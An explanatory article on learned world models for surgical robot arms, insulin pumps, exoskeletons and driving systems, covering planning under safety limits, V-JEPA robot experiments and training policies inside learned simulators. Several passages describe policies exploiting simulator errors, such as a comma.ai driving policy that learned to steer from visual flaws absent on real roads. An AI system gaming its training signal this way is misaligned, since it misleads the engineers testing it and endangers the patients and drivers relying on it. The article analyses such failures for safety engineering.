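# Learned world models and the safety of robots and wearable devices in healthcare and other physical settings

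## What a learned world model is and what it does in a robot or wearable device

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action that a machine might take. Engineers build such models for robots, cars and wearable devices so the machine can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), names three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictive networks: its predictions depend on the action, they can be chained over many steps, and they inform a decision. A network that labels an X-ray as healthy or diseased lacks the first two.

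An embodied agent is a system that senses the physical world and acts in or on it, such as a robot, a car, an insulin pump or an exoskeleton. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's AI researchers, also counts camera glasses, because they take in the wearer's surroundings and help the wearer act. This stretches the term a little, because glasses give advice that the wearer can ignore, whereas a pump delivers insulin directly and may deliver too much. The paper proposes world models for both robots and wearables, arguing that networks trained to predict the next word or pixel use their capacity on detail and miss what planning needs. Meta makes such glasses, and the paper is more useful as a description of a research programme than as evidence that the programme works.

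### From an observation to a rollout

Researchers already work on robot arms that pass surgical instruments to nurses. *RoboAssist* (2026), a paper on a humanoid surgical assistant, cites earlier systems that used speech recognition to help deliver instruments, or predicted from keyhole-surgery video which instrument the team would need.

The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the arm, the instrument and the nurse's hand are, how fast each is moving, and how firmly the gripper is holding the instrument. The arm has no direct access to the state, only to observations, which are camera images, joint angles and force readings. An action is a command, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward. Because observations are partial (a tray may hide the nurse's fingers), the model uses recent observations and actions to compute a latent state.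 This is a compressed internal description, in practice a list of numbers, from which the model makes all its predictions.

A one-step prediction computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. The nurse may do several things next, so many models return a probability for each possible next state instead of a single answer. This is usually written p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state, a is the action and t is the time. In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Ten predictions of a tenth of a second each cover one second of the handover. The rollout uses no new camera images after the start, so an error in the second prediction carries into the third.

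Rollouts let a robot plan. For example, a robot arm that uses model predictive control predicts the results of several command sequences, carries out only the first step of the best one, then takes a new image and repeats the process.

From then on the arm works in closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it observes next. When the arm advances, the nurse may reach out or pull back. In recorded data, the nurse makes the same movement whatever the model proposes, so a model can score well without being tested on the consequences of its own choices. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that "closed loop" is also used for systems that revise their own model based on what they meet in deployment. In the sense used here, an arm can run in closed loop with a model that never changes.

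Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which the model is used. For example, if the training recordings show only right-handed nurses under bright lamps, a left-handed nurse in a room dimmed for keyhole surgery is a distribution shift, even though nobody in the room would notice anything odd.

### The parts of a model

Zidan and colleagues describe four parts, the last of them optional:

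- The encoder turns observations into the latent state.
- The dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. It is the core of the model.
- The reward predictor gives a predicted state a score. For the handover, the score might be high when the instrument lies in the nurse's palm and low when a blade touches a glove.
- The decoder turns a latent state back into an image. It supplies a training signal, and it lets people look at what the model predicts.

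A world model predicts what will happen, and it normally counts as separate from the policy, the rule or network that chooses an action from what the machine observes. Some papers use the term more broadly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists planning among a world model's roles, and *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes networks that turn an image and an instruction directly into robot commands. The narrower usage is more helpful for safety because an accident can come from a wrong prediction or from a bad choice based on a correct one, and the two need different repairs.

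Designers also have to decide what the model should predict. Some models predict future images or sensor readings, which people can inspect but which take a lot of computation to produce. These predictions can also mislead. A predicted video may show the forceps landing neatly in the palm even though the model has the grip force quite wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety research, that realistic images can hide physical errors of this sort.

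Other models predict only latent states. They need less computation, so a planner can compare more options in the time it has, but nobody can look at a list of numbers and tell whether it represents the nurse's thumb. Wang and colleagues add that a latent state can hold enough to predict the reward and still lack a fact needed to choose between safe actions. If the training score counts only delivered instruments, for example, the latent state may omit the direction in which the blade faces. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plays Go and chess at superhuman level with a purely task-driven state. It predicts only rewards, values and moves, and never reconstructs the board. But a score in an operating room does not cover everything that matters, as the final score does in Go.

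Joint-embedding models are a type of latent world model. During training, the model predicts a description of a future or hidden part of the data, and that prediction is compared with the description an encoder computes from the actual data, not with pixels. *Clin-JEPA*, a paper on hospital records, compares these models with another family that also has an encoder and a predictor that moves a latent state forward in time. The other family must reconstruct the observations or match clinical outcomes, while joint-embedding models only need their descriptions to predict one another.

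### A short history

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an added module that predicts future inputs from past inputs and actions. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the idea its modern form. Its system had an encoder of about 4.3 million parameters, a predictor of about 420,000 and a controller of 867. On a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900 points, the controller averaged 632 when it received only the encoded current frame and 906 when it also received the predictor's internal memory. In a second game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely within the model's predictions and then moved it to the real game. PlaNet later planned in a latent state computed from images, and the Dreamer family trained policies on sequences predicted in a latent state. *Nature* published the third version, DreamerV3, in 2025. According to *Beyond static risk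 scores*, a paper on surgical risk, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 control tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. A related system, DayDreamer, learned on physical robots. Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding design as part of a wider plan for machine intelligence, and Meta applied it to video in its V-JEPA models. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. The best-known results in this line of work come from games and simulated tasks, where a failed attempt causes no physical harm.

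### Learned models and hand-written simulators

Robotics had simulators long before it had world models. In a physics simulator, engineers write equations for gravity, contact and friction, and enter the masses and shapes of the objects. An example from wearable medicine is the UVA/PADOVA simulator of type 1 diabetes. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the simulators that explicitly encode biological mechanisms and treatment responses.

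The difference between a physics simulator and a learned world model matters for any safety argument. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model carries assumptions about its data and how far it generalises. An engineer can state that an equation holds for rigid tools and dry grippers, then check whether the tools are rigid and the grippers dry. It is much harder to check whether a situation resembles the training recordings. However, nobody has good equations for how a tired nurse reaches for a clamp, and a learned model can at least pick up regularities from recordings. Some designs combine the two by having a network learn only what the equations leave out.

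Liu and colleagues also distinguish world models from digital twins, which are high-fidelity replicas of one system, such as a patient's heart. A world model can learn regularities that hold across many patients or robots.

### Three jobs, three safety questions

A world model can choose actions on the device, provide simulations for training and testing before the device is used, or check actions at run time. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that each role calls for a different test, and safety also needs to be tested differently for each role.

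When the model helps to choose actions, it needs to rank them correctly in the situations that the device meets. Good average accuracy does not guarantee this, because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, and that search can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. Wang and colleagues describe how this could cause an accident with a hidden obstacle, and the same steps could occur in the handover. The nurse's fingers pass behind the tray, the latent state no longer represents them, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the arm has too little time left to stop.

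A world model used for simulation before deployment may never reach the hospital. Engineers train a policy on the model's rollouts, or test a finished policy in them, and install only the policy. They then need to know whether results from the model hold on the real machine. Even without the model installed, the policy can retain biases from the predicted experience it was trained on. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of test evidence depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether its simulated conditions cover those of actual use. A policy trained and tested in the same model could learn to exploit an error in the model, then pass the test because of that same error.

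When a world model is used for checking, another component proposes an action and the world model predicts the result. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a model that scores the predicted consequences of candidate actions at the moment of decision. A safety filter, a run-time check that lets a proposed action through or replaces it with a safer one, can act on the score. To improve safety, the check has to catch dangerous actions that the proposing component missed, and do so in time, since a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in a tenth of a second.

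Wearable devices can use world models in the same ways. An insulin pump could use a model of its wearer's glucose to pick the next dose, test a dosing rule on simulated patients, or block a dose that another program proposes.

### The four levels in medical reviews

Medical reviews often sort world models by what they can do. The scale comes from Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*.

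| Level | What the model does | In the handover |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Predicts how things develop over time | Where the nurse's hand will be in half a second |
| L2 | Predicts the result of a given action | Where hand and instrument will be if the arm advances now |
| L3 | Compares the results of alternative actions, to support a decision | What follows from advancing, waiting or lowering the instrument |
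| L4 | Plans or controls | The arm moves on the basis of its own predictions |

Foresight, which forecasts a patient's next diagnoses from hospital records, is at L1. Its training data includes treatments, but a doctor cannot enter a treatment and have the model predict its effect. A model that forecasts a brain tumour's growth under a given plan of surgery, chemotherapy and radiation reaches L2. MeWM, a model for liver cancer, approaches L3 because it proposes several treatments, simulates how the tumour might look after each, and estimates survival.

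The reviews disagree about how far up the scale healthcare models have reached. Qazi and colleagues call L4 rare, Zidan and colleagues find no medical model there, and *Beyond static risk scores* puts healthcare no higher than L2. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions. Qazi and colleagues count a robot as L4 when learned dynamics drive its control policy, while Zidan and colleagues describe L4 as recommending or optimising treatment autonomously. Robots can reach the higher levels more easily because a tool's position and force are well-defined actions, whereas a "therapy" is often recorded without a precise dose or timing. L3 is hard to reach for a more fundamental reason, which is that a patient receives one treatment and nobody can observe what the other would have done.

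None of the levels measures safety. An L4 arm may injure people, and an L1 forecast that nobody acts on can hardly do so. (*Agentic World Modeling* has its own scale, from L1 to L3, with different meanings.)

### Safe and controllable

A system is safe when the harm it does stays below a stated rate in stated conditions. A safety claim for the arm would have to name the harm (say, a cut through a glove), the highest acceptable number of such cuts per hundred thousand handovers, and the rooms, instruments and staff to which that number applies. The claim can't be tested without a rate, and if it omits the conditions, people may take a good record in one hospital as evidence that the arm is safe in the next, where distribution shift may have made that record worthless.

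A system is controllable when people can set its goals and limits, interrupt it, and foresee what it will do. The technical literature also uses the word for a property of the network itself. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a model controllable when its predictions respond correctly to a change of action. A robot arm's network could have this property even if the nurse had no way to stop the arm.

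Safety and controllability don't always go together. A robot arm that stops on command may still drop scalpels, and one that has rarely injured anyone may move in ways that no one beside it can predict. An arm can often freeze in place when interrupted, but an exoskeleton that loses power in the middle of a step may let its wearer fall, so its designers must provide a safe way to stop as well as a stop button.

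## The case for machines that plan with a learned model under explicit limits

Yann LeCun argues that a machine can be safe and controllable if it predicts what its actions will do, then searches for a plan that completes its task within limits people have set. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start AMI Labs. AMI Labs says it is targeting fields where safety really matters, especially "industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics, healthcare, and beyond".

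In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun contrasted this kind of planning with a network that maps the current state directly to an action. In his diagram of a planning machine, a task cost scores the final predicted state, and guardrail costs score the predicted states along the way. For the arm that hands instruments to a nurse, the task cost would fall as the clamp gets closer to the nurse's palm, and a guardrail cost would rise as the arm presses harder on the hand.

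An explicit limit is useful for safety because it is a separate part of the machine. An engineer can lower the permitted force without retraining anything, and after an accident can compare the force the model predicted with the force the sensors recorded. A network that turns images directly into motor commands contains no explicit force limit or force prediction, so to make it gentler, engineers have to retrain it and then test whether its behaviour changed as intended.

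LeCun goes further in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, calling prediction "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". (Gamble writes that AMI is a portfolio company of the investment firm Zetta, and the article is friendly.) "The only way" seems too strong, because engineers can also put a safety filter around a direct policy to block individual commands. But the filter still needs a prediction of what each command will lead to, which supports part of LeCun's argument.

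LeCun also told Gamble that if you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict the exact direction. He therefore prefers joint-embedding models, which can leave such details out of the latent state. That is sensible for a pen, but the direction in which a scalpel falls is just as hard to predict and determines whether somebody gets cut. For a safety limit to work, the model must retain the range of dangerous possibilities even when it can't predict which one will happen.

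Gamble also argues that world models have an advantage in training data. Direct policies learn mostly from data collected while people operate robots by remote control. This data is slow to collect, and what the policies learn from it is tied to one robot's body. A dropped object falls the same way whichever robot dropped it, so a world model can learn this from ordinary video.

### The company so far

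AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures among the investors, and names the French digital health company Nabla as an early partner. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, co-founded Nabla, so the partnership is not fully independent. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, the partnership aims to simulate operational complexity and reduce cognitive load in busy healthcare settings, which does not directly involve robots or wearables.

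AMI launched with no product and no research results of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out. In September 2026, co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and he gave no product plans or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The case for AMI's approach therefore rests on LeCun's argument and on experiments done elsewhere, mostly at Meta.

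### The planning problem

Control engineers can write "do the task, within limits" as a constrained optimisation. Let s₀ be the current state, and let action a₁ lead to state s₁, action a₂ to s₂, and so on for H steps. The planner has to

maximise over a₁, …, a_H:  E[ r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H) ]

subject to:  P( c(s_k) > L for at least one k from 1 to H ) < δ

Here r is the task value of a state, and E is the average over the possible futures the model predicts. The function c measures a harm, such as the force on the nurse's hand, and L is the limit on that harm. P is the probability that the harm exceeds L at any point in the plan, and δ (delta) is the highest probability the designers will accept.

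Suppose the arm plans one step ahead (H = 1), with a force limit of 20 newtons and a δ of 1%. The model predicts three things the nurse's hand might do. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate action | Hand stays still (90%) | Hand moves forward (9.5%) | Hand turns over (0.5%) | Average value | Chance of exceeding 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance fast | value 10, force 8 N | value 10, force 31 N | value 0, force 26 N | 9.95 | 10% |
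| Advance slowly | value 8, force 3 N | value 8, force 12 N | value 0, force 22 N | 7.96 | 0.5% |
| Wait | value 1, force 0 N | value 3, force 4 N | value 0, force 0 N | 1.19 | 0% |

The fast advance has the highest value, 0.90 × 10 + 0.095 × 10 = 9.95, but it exceeds the force limit in two of the three futures. Their probabilities add up to 10%, so the planner rejects it. The two remaining actions satisfy the constraint, and the slow advance has the higher value, so the arm advances slowly.

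The result could be different if the designers treated the limit as a cost to be weighed against the task. LeCun's lecture describes guardrail objectives as implementing "safety constraints" but labels them as costs in the diagram. Suppose the planner subtracts 20 points multiplied by the probability of excessive force. The fast advance then scores 9.95 − 2 = 7.95 and the slow one 7.96 − 0.1 = 7.86, so the arm advances fast. With a penalty of 30 points, the slow advance scores higher again. A hard constraint would rule out the fast advance however valuable the task was.

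Every probability in the table comes from the learned model. Suppose nurses in this hospital turn their hands over in 3% of handovers, but rarely did so in the training recordings. The slow advance then exceeds the force limit 3% of the time, three times the accepted rate, while the planner still calculates 0.5%. With the correct probabilities, the planner would have waited. The constraint limits the risk predicted by the model, so it protects the nurse only as far as those predictions are right.

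Even with a perfect model, δ must be chosen carefully. If each handover takes a single plan, a δ of 1% per plan permits up to 1,000 excessive contacts in 100,000 handovers. If the arm replans ten times during a handover, the chance of at least one excessive contact can approach 10%.

Another gap between this equation and the models that LeCun's supporters have built is that the constraint requires a probability, while most joint-embedding planners produce a single prediction. In the example, a model that predicted only the most likely future would give 8 newtons for the fast advance. That is well under the limit, so the planner would choose the fast advance, which breaks the limit one time in ten. Designers could compensate with a wider margin (a limit of 5 newtons would rule out the fast advance), but they would have to know how wide to make it.

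In his lecture, LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones, which score how well a predicted outcome fits without having to turn the score into a probability. *VJEPA* (2026), by contrast, describes a joint-embedding model that predicts a probability distribution over future latent states. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, this approach has so far been verified only in theory and in toy experiments.

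### What the robot experiments found

The best-known evidence for planning in a latent state is *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025). They first trained a joint-embedding model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a table-top robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task or reward labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the recent camera frames, the gripper's position and a command, and predicts the encoder's representation of the next frame.

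To set a task, the researchers gave the system an image of the desired result. Before each movement of the arm, the planner sampled 800 possible commands, used the model to predict the latent state each would produce, and measured how far that state was from the latent state of the goal image. It then sampled again around the best commands, for ten rounds in all.

The team ran this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a direct policy that they had fine-tuned on recordings of the same type of arm. These are the average success rates:

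| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is evidence that a planner can work in a new room without new training data. It also supports LeCun's preference for predicting latent representations rather than pixels. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, each command took 4 minutes to compute, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. In the laboratory where they compared the two, the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing the cup when it used Cosmos.

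The experiment is much weaker evidence about safety, because the planner had no guardrails. Its only objective was to minimise the distance to the goal image. The researchers did cap each movement at about 13 centimetres, but they did so because larger commands were rare in the training data and the model handled them less well. The arm worked only on stationary objects, and it took 16 seconds per command, which is far too slow to respond to a nurse's moving hand. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked across the experiments, so success in a new laboratory does not show that the system would work in any laboratory.

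*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) followed this up at Meta with models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on recordings from 12 types of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute increased, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing an object. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but the task was harder because RoboJEPA had only the final image, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC also received intermediate images showing the object first in the gripper and then near its destination.

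Some of the failures matter for safety. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. In a simulated kitchen with an appliance in the way, models with fewer than 300 million parameters tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of it. Larger models got past the appliance reliably only after Zholus and colleagues trained them on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones. So a model that can move an arm to a target may still fail to predict what the arm will drop or hit. More computing power helps, but Zholus and colleagues think their models are already close to the limit of what they can learn from the present data. Planning still took several seconds on multiple processors, the model predicted only one outcome for each action, and the objective again contained no limit on harm.

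The comparison with direct policies was also less favorable this time. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, though it failed every attempt at lifting. Zholus and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, because the policies took written instructions instead of goal images and were trained differently. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that planning beats direct policies in general.

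Other work suggests that the predictor's design matters as well as its size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and reports an overall success rate of 86.1% in robot-arm planning, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. If results like this hold up on hardware, object-based prediction could also help with guardrails, because a rule such as "keep the blade away from the hand" is easier to express when the latent state represents the blade and the hand separately.

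Other robots act by first predicting what should happen. Gamble reports that the robot company 1X trains one model on internet video and first-person footage, and a second model converts the predicted scene into movements. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach with latent states, training the predictor and the part that produces actions together. In 20 trials per task on a real two-armed robot, its best version succeeded 75% of the time at clearing a table and 85% of the time at racking saucers.

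Such robots, often counted as successes for world models, show that learning to predict helps a robot learn to act. They offer less support for planning under limits, because they predict a desirable future and then produce actions to match it. The constraint in the planning equation requires a prediction of what a particular action will lead to, including bad results. For example, a robot can predict the saucer in the rack without estimating the chance of breaking it.

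### Precedents in industry

Planning with a model is much older than neural networks of this kind. LeCun's lecture traces it to optimal control in the early 1960s, when engineers worked out how to calculate a sequence of controls from a system's equations. Process plants use a similar method called model predictive control. A controller for a chemical reactor, for example, chooses valve settings that keep the predicted temperature and pressure within the operators' limits. DeepMind's work on cooling data centres is a closer precedent because it used machine learning to control industrial equipment, with layers of checks.

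These cases make LeCun's proposal more plausible, since they involve machinery that can do real damage. But the method is easier to apply in a plant than in an operating room, where the handover arm has no gauge for what the nurse is about to do. In a plant, gauges already measure the important quantities, the limits come from the known properties of the equipment, and a reactor usually changes slowly enough for an operator to step in. Separate checks can also compare a reading with a limit without relying on the learned model.

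### Who writes the guardrails?

A planner follows only the limits people give it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a 2023 post about LeCun's 2022 architecture paper that writing those limits is itself an unsolved problem.

How serious the objection is depends on the harm. Contact force is a fairly easy case because it has units and a sensor can measure it. Even so, the planner has to predict future force from a latent state. Engineers would probably train another network to do this, and that network will make mistakes that the planner's search can exploit.

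Other limits are hard to write at all. Suppose the designers limit the contact force and reward quick delivery. The fastest route might take the blade two centimetres past the nurse's face, with a contact force of zero. A human assistant wouldn't need a rule against this. The designers can add a rule about faces once they notice the problem, then perhaps rules about the sterile tray and blocking the surgeon's view, but they have no obvious way of knowing when the list is complete. A direct policy may have an advantage here. If it learned from recordings of careful people, it may have picked up habits that no one thought to write down, although no one can be sure it will keep to them in a new situation.

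In his lecture, LeCun places guardrails at more than one level of planning. A high-level plan could limit which areas the arm may enter, and the level below could limit its force. This would make the rules easier to organise, but LeCun does not explain how engineers should write them or check that they are sufficient.

In a remark to Newsweek about controllability in general, LeCun said of such systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", meaning the goals that people give them (quoted in VentureBeat). This is a weak answer to Byrnes, because a missing limit matters most in a machine that pursues exactly the goals it has been given. The remark also assumes an accurate model, since the planner selects an action that its model predicts will accomplish the goal.

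At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, LeCun again rejected scenarios in which AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). But someone who agrees with him about those scenarios may still not know how to write the rules for a surgical assistant.

The objection is weakest where doctors already define the harm with a number. LeCun's example, in the interview with Gamble, is planning a patient's treatment to control blood sugar. Doctors consider a glucose level below 70 milligrams per decilitre too low, so an insulin pump could use that as its limit L, and a sensor under the skin could show how often the wearer's glucose falls below it. The difficult part is predicting glucose after a meal the wearer forgot to enter or during a run for the bus.

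## The case for keeping the model off the device, as a simulator for training and testing

A planner on the device needs correct predictions quickly, while somebody is depending on them. Many engineers avoid this requirement by using the world model only to train and test a policy before deployment.

Their main argument is that real-world data is too scarce. According to NVIDIA's *Developing Healthcare Robotics with GPU-Native Medical Physics Simulation*, most teams building medical robots have hundreds of demonstrations, but a robust system would need tens of thousands. Even millions would leave out the most important cases, because unusual anatomy and complications are too rare. Teams can't stage these cases either, since a hospital can't let a robot cause haemorrhages for practice and a car company can't send lorries the wrong way down a motorway. NVIDIA sells the chips that run such simulations,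 so it has a financial interest in this argument, but the argument holds regardless.

Mistakes in a simulator also hurt nobody. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to raise a score, because the policy has to make many mistakes before it performs well. NVIDIA argues that a policy that only copies people stops improving near the limits of what they demonstrated, and that trial and error can take it further.

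The software left on the device can be fairly simple. Slow computation like that which held back V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't endanger anyone in a simulator, and the policy trained there may be small enough for a battery-powered wearable. If the policy stays fixed after installation, testers can examine the exact version that patients will use. However, without a planner on the device, engineers lose the planner's separate force limit.

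### Training on predicted observations

For the arm that hands instruments to a nurse, training would go like this:

1. Engineers give the world model a real starting point, such as two seconds of camera images from a recorded handover.
2. The policy receives the latest image and chooses an action, perhaps moving the gripper two centimetres forward.
3. The world model predicts the next image, given that action.
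4. A scoring rule rates the result. The score rises as the clamp nears the palm and drops sharply if a blade touches the glove.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a few seconds of simulated time. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that it chooses high-scoring actions more often, and the process starts again from another recording.

After the first step, the policy receives only predicted images, which depend on its own actions. Recordings of a skilled person can't respond to the policy's actions in this way. The person also rarely drifts off course, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery, and a policy that copies them can make a small error and soon reach situations that weren't in its training data. Inside the model, the policy makes such errors and has to recover from them. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*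 (2026) points out that training in the model makes the policy's performance sensitive to the model's accuracy and bias.

The world model can also replace the scoring rule by acting as a teacher. The company comma.ai makes openpilot, software that steers ordinary cars and controls their speed while the driver supervises. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains it. The world model receives the recent past and a piece of the future, taken from a recording of a human driver. Suppose the policy lets the simulated car drift half a metre to the left. The world model has information about where the human driver was a few seconds later, so it can predict a path back to that position, and the policy learns to produce the same steering. The policy has no access to the future, so it must learn to work out where to go from the road ahead.

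### Producing rare cases

Engineers can create an unusual situation by changing the action. In one comma.ai test, engineers command a one-metre deviation, then let the model recover. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, replays real drives with a different decision, so its engineers can ask, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.

Learned simulators can also change the scene. The announcement of the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) describes moving other road users, altering traffic signals and road layouts, and using written instructions to change the weather or create an entirely new scene. Its examples include a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and an elephant.

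Surgical simulators need examples of failure in their training data. If every recording shows successful stitching, a model may predict that the needle goes in however badly the robot aims it. NVIDIA (2026) reports that it therefore trained its surgical simulator, Cosmos-H-Dreams, on dropped needles, missed stitches and failed knots as well as successes. It lists generating rare failures on demand as a future use.

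A learned model has the least data about the events that are hardest to record. Waymo's answer is that its model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can draw on events that no Waymo car has met. That is plausible for the elephant, because the car mostly needs to notice a large animal and slow down, and the exact gait hardly matters. It is less reassuring for a torn artery. The right response there depends on how fast the blood hides the tear and how the tissue moves under the instrument, and a generated bleed could look convincing but be wrong about both.

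### Errors that flatter the policy

No simulator is exact, so the case for this approach depends on whether the errors overstate or understate the danger. In an invented example, a fast handover earns 10 points, a slow one earns 8, and a cut loses 1,000. The slow handover never cuts the nurse, while the fast one does 1% of the time in reality but only 0.1% of the time in the simulator.

In the simulator, the fast handover averages 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9 points, so the policy learns to move fast. In the hospital, it averages 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0 points and cuts someone once per hundred handovers. The reverse error does less harm. If the real rate is 0.1% and the simulator gives 1%, the policy learns to move slowly, which wastes a little time and earns 8 points instead of 9.

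Training, like a planner's search, can favour actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. This happened with an earlier, hand-written simulator at comma.ai, which shifted recorded images to show the view from a slightly different position. The shifting left visual flaws that varied with the distance from the original path. As the company explains in the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the policy used those flaws, which are absent on a real road, to predict which way to steer.

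In *openpilot 0.11*, its 2026 release notes, comma.ai argues that a learned simulator improves with more data and computation, and that a policy smaller than the simulator "won't cheat". This seems too confident, because even a small network can learn a simple clue, such as a blur on one side of the image whenever the car has drifted that way. The company shows that its generated images improve with more data and a larger model, but better images may still contain flaws the policy could exploit.

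comma.ai's other, more convincing precaution is to add delays and disturbances to the steering, accelerator and brakes during training, so the policy can't rely on the simulated car responding exactly as predicted. Engineers can thus make training harder than real use without knowing exactly where the simulator is wrong, but the disturbances help only with the kinds of error they resemble.

### What carmakers and driving companies have done

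Drivers already use a policy that comma.ai trained with a world model. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) describes an earlier version, in which the world model supplied the correct driving plan but the images still came from a hand-written simulator. In version 0.11, the world model supplies the images too. The company believes this is the first robotic system trained fully in a learned simulation to reach real users. The learned simulator has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving video. The driving policy is a small network whose input covers the last two seconds.

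The old simulator could show only small changes in speed, so policies trained in it did not reliably settle at a sensible speed on the highway. The new policy does this better in comma.ai's simulated test, and users of the pre-release version now choose the mode in which the policy controls speed more often than conventional cruise control. But people may prefer a mode that is no safer, and the release notes give no rate of crashes or of drivers taking over. *comma.ai openpilot*, a page on a personal website, dates the release to 17 March 2026 and lists more than 20,000 users and 300 million miles, though earlier versions must account for most of those miles. The system also includes hand-written safety checks that compare values with fixed thresholds, and a driver who is supposed to intervene. So openpilot shows that a policy trained in a learned simulator can work on real roads under supervision,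 but it does not show that the policy could do without the driver.

Waymo's cars have no driver to intervene. The company reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on roads and billions in simulation, but it does not say how many of the simulated miles came from its new world model, announced in February 2026. The model generates camera images together with lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. According to Waymo, methods that rebuild a scene from recorded images break down visibly when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, while the learned model keeps producing a consistent scene. This lets testers explore more routes, but it also removes a useful sign that the simulator has gone beyond its evidence. The announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated events match real ones.

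Huawei combines real driving data with a virtual "world engine" that generates difficult traffic scenarios for training its Qiankun ADS 5 driving system. CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt* reports that more than 25 car brands use Huawei's driving technology, but it gives no results for the generated scenarios. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after reinforcement learning inside a world model. The researchers measured this improvement in simulation, so some of it could come from the policy adapting to simulators.

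### Physics and learned video in surgical simulation

NVIDIA offers developers of medical robots two kinds of simulator. Its physics solvers handle contact, friction and motion. Its Cosmos-H models learn from video how a surgical scene looks and changes, and some of them predict the next images from the robot's movements. NVIDIA acknowledges that these predictions can look realistic without the explicit physical guarantees of a numerical solver. It considers the physics simulators essential for user trust and quantitative assessment, and uses the learned ones to add variety and realistic appearance and to simulate scenes that are impractical to model from first principles.

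One of the solvers simulates a catheter moving through a patient's blood vessels. It treats the catheter as a flexible rod, calculates how each segment bends, twists and stretches, and produces matching X-ray images. NVIDIA has run 512 of these simulations at once to train policies.

A simulator built on written equations can also make a policy look better than it is. In the current release of NVIDIA's simulator, the vessel walls are rigid. When the simulated catheter passes through a wall, the software puts it back inside and lets it keep sliding. A policy could therefore learn to push hard against a bend, because the simulated vessel cannot stretch or tear. But NVIDIA has published this assumption, so a developer can add a penalty for pressing on the wall. The company also plans to add walls that deform.

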